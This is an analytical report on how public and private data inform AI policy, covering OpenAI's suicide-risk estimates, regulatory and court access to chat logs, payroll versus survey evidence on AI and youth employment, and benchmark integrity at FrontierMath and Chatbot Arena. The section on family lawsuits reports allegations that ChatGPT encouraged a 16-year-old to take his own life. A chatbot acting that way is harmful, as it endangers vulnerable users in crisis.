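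Suppose the 0.15 percent is the share of users the system flagged. If it flagged nobody by mistake but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.3 percent, or 2.4 million people. If it missed nobody but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, the true share would be about 0.05 percent, or 400,000 people. The post gives neither error rate, so readers cannot narrow this range.

OpenAI also estimated that its updated model gave 65 percent fewer inadequate responses about suicide in real use, but it left out the rates before and after. Going from 20 to 7 percent or from 1 to 0.35 percent would each be a 65 percent reduction, but the remaining rate of inadequate responses would be twenty times higher in the first case.

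In a separate test, OpenAI ran the new model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide, picked because they were likely to produce bad answers. The model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time. OpenAI said that the error rates did not represent ordinary use, but ABC7 News reported the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had published no failure rate for ordinary use.

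### What one figure can support

Given the estimate of 1.2 million, regulators should not treat crisis conversations as isolated incidents. But the estimate does not show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves, since people who already have suicidal thoughts may bring them to a chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use ChatGPT.

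A weekly share is not enough to work out how many people are affected in a year. The total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

A second estimate would help if OpenAI used the same method, but the company has warned that later measurements may not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new crisis percentages. OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. A Chinese-language account based on Reuters, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), mentions no crisis figures in it either. According to the report, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes.

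Comparing the figure with other companies' figures is also hard, because the field still has no common standard for reporting usage. If another company reported a share of 0.05 percent, its users might be in less distress, or its detector might miss more cases.

Outsiders can test the safeguards, but they cannot count how often they fail in real use. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts.

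OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, 凤凰网 reports. Common Sense Media answered that some links had been in place long enough, and that the only accounts to produce alerts had weeks of sensitive chats. OpenAI's records of when it sent alerts could show how long parents usually wait. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists these delays among the unknowns, along with the number of linked accounts and how often the system misses a case.

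### What the FTC and California ask for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has the power to demand such records. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) dates the orders to September 11, 2025. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

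The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test and monitor their chatbots for harm before and after release, what they do to reduce it, and how they enforce age limits. It also asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and handle personal information from conversations. The answers could supply much of what OpenAI's post lacks, including a comparison between companies, because all seven received the same questions.

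The FTC decides whether anyone outside the agency benefits. The statute allows it to publish findings but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and a company can argue that its failure rates are both. The announcement did not promise a report or set a date for one. The FTC used the same power on social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

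California's law guarantees publication but covers much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 1, 2027. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so the term could include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Each company must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide. The report may contain nothing else, and the office must post data from it online.

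Referral counts are hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users of one chatbot express suicidal thoughts and the company refers 900 of them to a helpline. Another company has 5,000 such users and refers 500. The second company has five times as many at-risk users and doesn't refer most of them, but it would report fewer referrals.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits. Detection counts would have let readers calculate how many detected cases led to a referral, and auditors could have checked the detector. The final law still requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it does not let them include the results in their yearly report.

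### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders comes from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and they wanted chats to see whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and the two sides later agreed on 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that leaves out business customers. This sample would be far better for studying users in crisis than chats collected from volunteers.

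OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats for relevant conversations, but the publishers asked for the whole sample. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chats after removing identifying details.

OpenAI (2025) objected that a chat about someone's money or immigration status is still private after names, contact details and identification numbers are removed. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also argued that the order was far too broad, because by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, had a specific connection to their claims. For the rest, OpenAI proposed automated labels that would describe the chats without disclosing them.

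Wang had reasoned that the other conversations also mattered because they show what else people do with ChatGPT, which bears on OpenAI's defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

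OpenAI is right that a conversation about suicide can remain private, and even recognisable, after the name is gone. The main protection is therefore the protective order, a court order that limits who may see the evidence that the two sides exchange. The version in U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) has a label for highly confidential material that admits these readers:

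- the other side's outside lawyers and their staff;
- up to five of its in-house lawyers, none of whom may have a role in business or editorial decisions;
- experts who sign an undertaking;
- the court and its staff, and outside suppliers such as court reporters.

The lawyers and experts may see the material only where the litigation reasonably requires it. A few named executives may also see some of Microsoft's documents. A stricter confidentiality label excludes in-house lawyers. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the court applied that label even to tables counting keywords in a sample of conversations. The 20 million chats probably have similar protection. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says technical controls should stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

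Some findings about copyright from the sample are public. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a redacted brief from September 2026, reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' work, a rate of 0.00012 percent. According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found lower rates. The brief is one side's argument, and outsiders cannot check either count.

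The sample must also contain many conversations about suicide. If the share were 0.05 percent, as OpenAI estimated for messages in 2025, there would be about 10,000. A public health researcher could learn a great deal from them about how ChatGPT, at least in its older versions, responds to the subject. But the lawyers and experts with access are allowed to use them only for a copyright case.

### Suits by families and states

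Families can bypass these restrictions, because a parent who gets into a dead child's account can read the chats and quote them in public without OpenAI's permission. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. ABC7 News reported that Character.ai, the chatbot service of Character Technologies, also faced lawsuits over teenage suicides.

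Some families have spoken outside court. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. That kind of concealment matters a great deal when deciding whether a chatbot should alert a human, but a weekly percentage can't reveal it, and one case can't show how common it is.

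The families choose what to quote, and OpenAI cautions that initial court filings often omit relevant circumstances. Reading the filings fairly would require the full conversations and OpenAI's records of whether its systems flagged the chats and what staff did next. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A court could make OpenAI disclose whether such a backlog contributed to a particular death.

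By February 2026 a California court had combined some of the mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Combining the cases should make internal records easier to obtain, though a protective order like the one in the copyright case could keep them from the public until a trial. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Many states allow them to demand a company's documents before they file suit, so their complaints can draw on material that no family has. The claims in those complaints are still allegations until a court tests them.

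### What lawmakers had in time

California's governor approved SB 243 two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, so the 1.2 million figure cannot have influenced the law. The FTC had sent its orders only a month before the approval, and Wang had not yet ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million chats. The families' accounts were therefore the only evidence from these sources that legislators could have used. The Raines sued after the bill was introduced, so their case did not prompt it, but the case was public before the governor signed.

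A handful of deaths can persuade a legislature that a danger is real, but they are little help in deciding what companies should report. That may be one reason SB 243 requires companies to report the number of referrals, which is ambiguous. The legislature could amend the law to require companies to report the share of users who show suicidal intent, using a common definition, along with their detectors' error rates. OpenAI has already published such a share without exposing any user, so privacy is a poor reason to leave it out.

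## AI and jobs: public surveys against private payroll records

Outsiders have no public counterpart to a company's records of users in crisis, but anyone can use official employment statistics, so the dispute over whether AI is reducing entry-level employment allows a direct comparison of open and closed data. The closed data, from the payroll company ADP, show a marked fall in employment among young Americans in occupations where AI could do much of the work. The main open source, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, shows little disruption overall. By late 2026 the two sources looked less contradictory than at first, but neither could establish how much of the fall AI had caused.

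### The payroll study

ADP runs the payroll for more than 26 million American workers, about one in six, according to its research arm, ADP Research. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's monthly records of individual workers to follow employment after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The three Stanford economists sorted workers by age and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Exposure scores estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could greatly speed up. Employers' actual use of AI may differ.

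By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations had risen by 6 to 9 percent. A firm in trouble might cut young staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the economists also compared occupations within the same firm at the same time. With that control, they estimated a relative decline of 16 percent for young workers in exposed occupations. The estimate in the first version of the paper, from August 2025, was 13 percent.

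A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reported a gap of 19 percent. This measure is simpler than the one behind the earlier figures of 13 and 16 percent, so the new figure does not continue that series. Young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, which left it 19 percent lower in relative terms (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and the economists found no widespread job losses across the economy.

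ADP lets the Stanford researchers use anonymised individual records. Everyone else gets aggregate data, including a monthly dashboard that the university's Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP. *ADP Research Institute Payroll and Workforce Data*, an entry in a dataset directory, lists the records as restricted and aggregate reports as the means of access. ADP has good reasons for caution, since its clients' staffing and pay are confidential and a worker's age, job and salary history could reveal who they are. Anyone who wants to compare the current paper with an earlier version must also email the lab to request one, and the reason for this is less clear.

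### The survey study

*New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings, describes research by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. The researchers used the Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies the official unemployment rate, to measure how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

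The lab has repeated the analysis regularly. Its October 14, 2026 update still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Anyone can download the survey records and redo the calculation.

The Yale researchers said that their method would detect large effects on jobs but might miss small ones. They considered their results consistent with early harm to young workers. They needed private data to see where people actually use AI, and called on all the leading AI companies to publish usage data for individuals and businesses.

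### What 60,000 households can show

A fall in employment among young workers almost disappears in a total for all ages. The sample behind the dashboard had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample, and the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 38.3 percent. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed fifth hold about 2.8 percent of all jobs. A 16 percent fall in their employment would cut total employment by less than half a percent and lower the share of all workers who are in highly exposed jobs from 38.3 to 38.0 percent.

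Looking only at young workers avoids this dilution but leaves fewer people to count. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sample is random, that the survey finds one worker per household, and that young workers in a few exposed occupations make up 2 in every 1,000 workers. The table shows what happens if their employment falls by 16 percent.

| | Survey of 60,000 workers | Payroll sample of 4.6 million |
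|---|---|---|
| Young workers in these occupations before | 120 | 9,200 |
| Expected number after the fall | 101 | 7,728 |
| Range of measured changes, 95 percent of the time | −40% to +8% | −19% to −13% |

The CPS could easily show no fall, or even a small rise. Combining several months helps, but less than it would with a fresh sample each time, because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly. The survey is more precise for a broader group. It would include about 1,700 young workers across the most exposed fifth of occupations, so chance would move the measured change by only about 6 percentage points either way. Researchers can therefore use the CPS to look for a large, broad fall among young workers, but they have to separate the age groups first.

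### Why the payroll result is harder to check

ADP's sample is large but not random. The company calls it a convenience sample, meaning it covers only employers that buy ADP's services. The Stanford dashboard uses only 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for five years, and only their workers with an occupation code, which leaves fewer than a fifth of the workers ADP pays. If these firms differ from the rest of the economy, the sample's size doesn't correct for that.

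Brynjolfsson and colleagues openly report the weaknesses in their findings. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of the education, health care and public administration sectors. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that control for a firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. The 13 and 16 percent figures come from estimates with this control. Outsiders learned of the problem only because the economists disclosed it, and cannot try other methods on the same records.

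Official statistics also have weaknesses. The government's quarterly count covers more than 95 percent of employment but appears five or six months after the quarter ends, and it is broken down by industry, employer size and place. The CPS has no data for October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no jobs report during a government shutdown, as Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* points out, while ADP can keep publishing.

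### Where the dispute stands

The most direct check on public data so far gives the payroll study partial support. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the ratio

(*Y*ₓ / *Y*ₙ) ÷ (*O*ₓ / *O*ₙ)

where *Y* and *O* are the numbers of young and older workers, *x* marks exposed jobs and *n* all others. In the CPS, the ratio had fallen by about 12 percent in the period up to September 2026. But when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the fall was only 2 percent and could easily have been chance. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, public statistics from administrative records, the ratio fell by about 16 percent by the end of 2025. These statistics classify workers by industry, so the exposure of their occupations has to be estimated.

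Meng and Chen then applied the method to the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI, and found similar falls of about 15 and 18 percent. But in those recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. The comparison shows that this measure can fall sharply without generative AI, though it doesn't rule out AI as a cause today.

Studies of other records also disagree more about the cause than about the pattern. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, American résumés and job adverts show junior employment falling sharply at firms that adopt AI. Danish researchers found the same age pattern as in the ADP data, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This counts against the AI explanation, since the fall should be larger where AI is in use. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. In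 France, fewer young workers were hired into highly exposed jobs, and fewer had their contracts terminated.

Evidence from job adverts raises doubts about the timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which adverts for AI-exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it persists when they control for exposure to rate increases and remote work. They also find the declines concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They identify these occupations using the Anthropic Economic Index, so they rely on one private company's data to interpret another's.

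In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey and found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. Openings in exposed occupations could still have fallen if graduates found other work or stayed out of the labour market for other reasons.

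There is fairly good evidence that young workers have weaker access to jobs exposed to AI, but hardly any that AI caused a decline of a specific percentage. Bengio and colleagues gave policymakers a similar picture early on, reporting in February 2026 that the evidence was mixed. Two national studies had found no discernible effect on overall employment, while others had found declines for younger workers. Private payroll records from ADP revealed these declines quickly, and public data later showed that they were probably not limited to ADP's clients. Determining the cause would require records that link employers' hiring decisions to their use of AI, which the public American datasets lack.

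### The departures from OpenAI

AI companies hold some of the missing information and employ economists to study it. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. At least two members of its economic research team had left over this, according to four sources cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. One, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

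OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that this work covered possible disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message after Cunningham's departure, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes, because it puts the technology into the world. Chatterji reports to the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

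These accounts are evidence of a dispute about editorial control, but none identifies a finding that OpenAI withheld. The reporting line gives some reason for concern, since the people who manage a company's public image have an interest in which studies appear. OpenAI could address much of the suspicion by listing the economic studies it begins and later stating which ones it published.

### Bills and state laws on job losses

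Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile the data into a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. The proposal was still a bill on December 3, 2026, according to Giella's review of the field, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

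A second bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to voluntarily share data on their AI adoption. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July 2026 Senate hearing where the bill came up.

Some states already ask employers whether AI is involved in layoffs. New York added the question to its mass-layoff notices in 2025, and no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. The two counts cover different places and events, but the contrast suggests that employers' answers depend on who is asking. A chief executive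 may prefer to tell investors that AI made jobs unnecessary than to admit hiring too many people. Giving the same explanation on a state form has no such benefit and may attract regulators' attention.

Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 951 in September, and from July 2027 it will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs. The state will also have to publish a quarterly summary and to study how AI affects hiring.

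Layoff notices would miss most of what the payroll study found, because they don't cover young people who were never hired. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version of the Clarity Act, says the bill will also provide data on hiring shifts. But an employer would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI, which it may not know.

At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, proposed two changes that depend less on employers' explanations. One would link firms' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, so researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The other would add occupations to the wage records employers already report. The government could then publish figures much like ADP's for a far larger share of employers, though probably some months later.

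## Capability tests: who owns the questions and who sees the results

A capability test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single percentage, which reaches policymakers far more easily than payroll records or chats do. How much the percentage means depends partly on who could see the questions beforehand.

Anyone can rerun a public test and check it for mistakes, but its answers soon get into the web text that developers use to train models. A held-out test set remains informative for longer because its questions stay secret and developers cannot train models on them, but the public has to trust whoever holds the questions.

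Using a secret test can also expose it, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. The research institute Epoch AI avoided sending questions to the Chinese company DeepSeek by running a DeepSeek model on another firm's servers, according to the institute's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This works only for models that developers release for others to run.

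### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the mathematics test FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. At launch, Epoch AI reported that existing models solved less than 2 percent of them.

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. It owned them and had access to most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

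Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score. That day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not explain who owned the problems.

The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements covering their problems. Most believed that only Epoch would use the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the matter to wider attention in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing OpenAI's funding and its access to the data.

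Epoch also said in its statement that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an unnamed lab, so the contract does not explain why others heard nothing. Epoch accepted that failing to tell them was its own mistake.

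Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could still benefit from having the test. A company can run a test on many small experimental models, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. Its methods then gradually adapt to the problems, even though no model trains on them.

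### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25 percent on FrontierMath. *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this was with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. The announcement also included a second score of 10 percent or less, according to a comment from Epoch's side in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

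After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10 percent, lower than OpenAI had reported. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The different problems probably explain only part of the gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 and o3 solved none of the additional 110, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5 percent.

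Both scores can be accurate, but they measure different things. A consumer regulator would want to know what the model on sale can do, and the 25 percent score would greatly overstate that. An official worried about what OpenAI could do internally would learn more from the higher score.

### Problems that OpenAI cannot see

Epoch's first remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, where he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is sound, since a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

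OpenAI has all 290 private questions in the original FrontierMath problems, Tiers 1–3, and 237 of the solutions. Epoch withheld some questions as well as solutions when it added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, in July 2025, also with OpenAI's funding. Two of the 50 are public, and OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the other 48, but neither for the remaining 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures and compares the model's scores on the 28 problems OpenAI has with its scores on the 20 it doesn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* makes the same comparison for an earlier OpenAI model.

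| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had trained on the solutions should do better on the problems in the middle column. On Tier 4, both models did worse on them, perhaps because the held-out problems happen to be easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better where OpenAI has the solutions, a difference that Epoch found could be due to chance. With only 53 solutions held out, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way. The comparison gives no good evidence of cheating, but it could miss a sizeable advantage.

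Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside its results. It also had better terms when xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in 2025. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent for the model.

### Errors in a secret test

Restricting access to a test's questions limits who can find its mistakes. Epoch once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of FrontierMath problems and assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. OpenAI, which could read most of the test, later noticed more errors than expected, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them.

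The audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because some errors may not have changed the marking.

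All the models scored higher on the corrected test, but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Policymakers who relied on the old scores would have known roughly which models were ahead but underestimated what they could all do. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, a project to audit AI tests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the project as a source of consistent information on the tests' quality.

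### An outdated score in a policy report

Leading models have solved almost all of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and it solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. 量子位 reports that Epoch considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress.

| Date | Highest Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
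|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| November 2025 | 19% | original |
| January 2026 | 31% | original |
| June 2026 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | 98% | corrected |

The highest Tier 4 score that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could have cited, given its cut-off date, was 19 percent, from November 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro beat that score the month before the report was published. By September 2026 the score was at least nine months out of date, and the best model could solve nearly every problem in the test. A legislator who relied on the old score would have thought that research-level mathematics was still mostly beyond AI.

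Knowing the date of the score would not have helped much, because nobody could have predicted the record's later rise by extending its earlier one. The record rose by 14 points in the four months to November 2025 and by 57 in the five months to June 2026, partly because of the corrections.

### A public test without an answer key

Epoch's newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids the choice between secrecy and leaked answers by using problems that nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The questions and the testing software are public, and there is no answer key that a company could buy access to.

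The test also addresses selective disclosure. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about announcements of AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In their test, each model attempts all 68 conjectures with a budget of $300 per problem, and they report the failures too. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the first round, and four other models solved none. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the problems were no longer open, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős*.

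A published solution can enter training data, so the test will need new problems. The method also suits mathematics better than most subjects, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a laboratory procedure would work or whether legal advice is sound. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may understate its mathematical ability.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

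Chatbot Arena, the comparison site that supplied some of the open chat records, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors ask their own questions and vote for the better of two unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into scores. If two models score *a* and *b*, the first should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time.

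*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site let a few preferred developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

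Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates ability even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,300, and chance makes each measured score either 20 points too high or 20 too low, with equal probability. A single test gives 1,300 on average. A developer that tests two copies and publishes the better result will report 1,280 only if both scores are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore

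¼ × 1,280 + ¾ × 1,320 = 1,310.

With ten copies, all the scores are too low only once in 1,024 attempts, so the developer almost always publishes 1,320 even though the model has not improved.

In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real. To separate that part from luck, the site could score the chosen version using only votes that played no part in the choice. It could also publish how many versions each developer tested, which would at least give readers some idea of the size of the problem.

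*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found unequal access to the site's usage data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30 percent. A developer can use these data to train a model for the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask. In the paper's experiments, this training produced relative gains of up to 112 percent on such questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the related concern that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

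The site's operators disputed the paper's findings, saying that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that those who submitted fewer were not being treated unfairly. This partly answers the complaint about favouritism but not the statistical problem, because a developer that tests more versions still gets more chances at a lucky score. Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which is a reason to check their figures but does not affect the statistical argument.

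### Biology tests with restricted questions

Some biology tests are secret partly because their questions and answers may contain hazardous information. The American non-profit SecureBio and its partners therefore did not publish the questions in their Virology Capabilities Test, announced in 2025. AI developers and researchers have to ask for access.

The overall scores are public. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. Policymakers could learn from these scores, without anyone releasing a question, that a commercial model outperformed specialists on a sensitive subject, but they could not check the answer key themselves.

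Outside researchers checked Humanity's Last Exam, a large test with public questions in many subjects, and concluded that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Their account, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, notes that the test's reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

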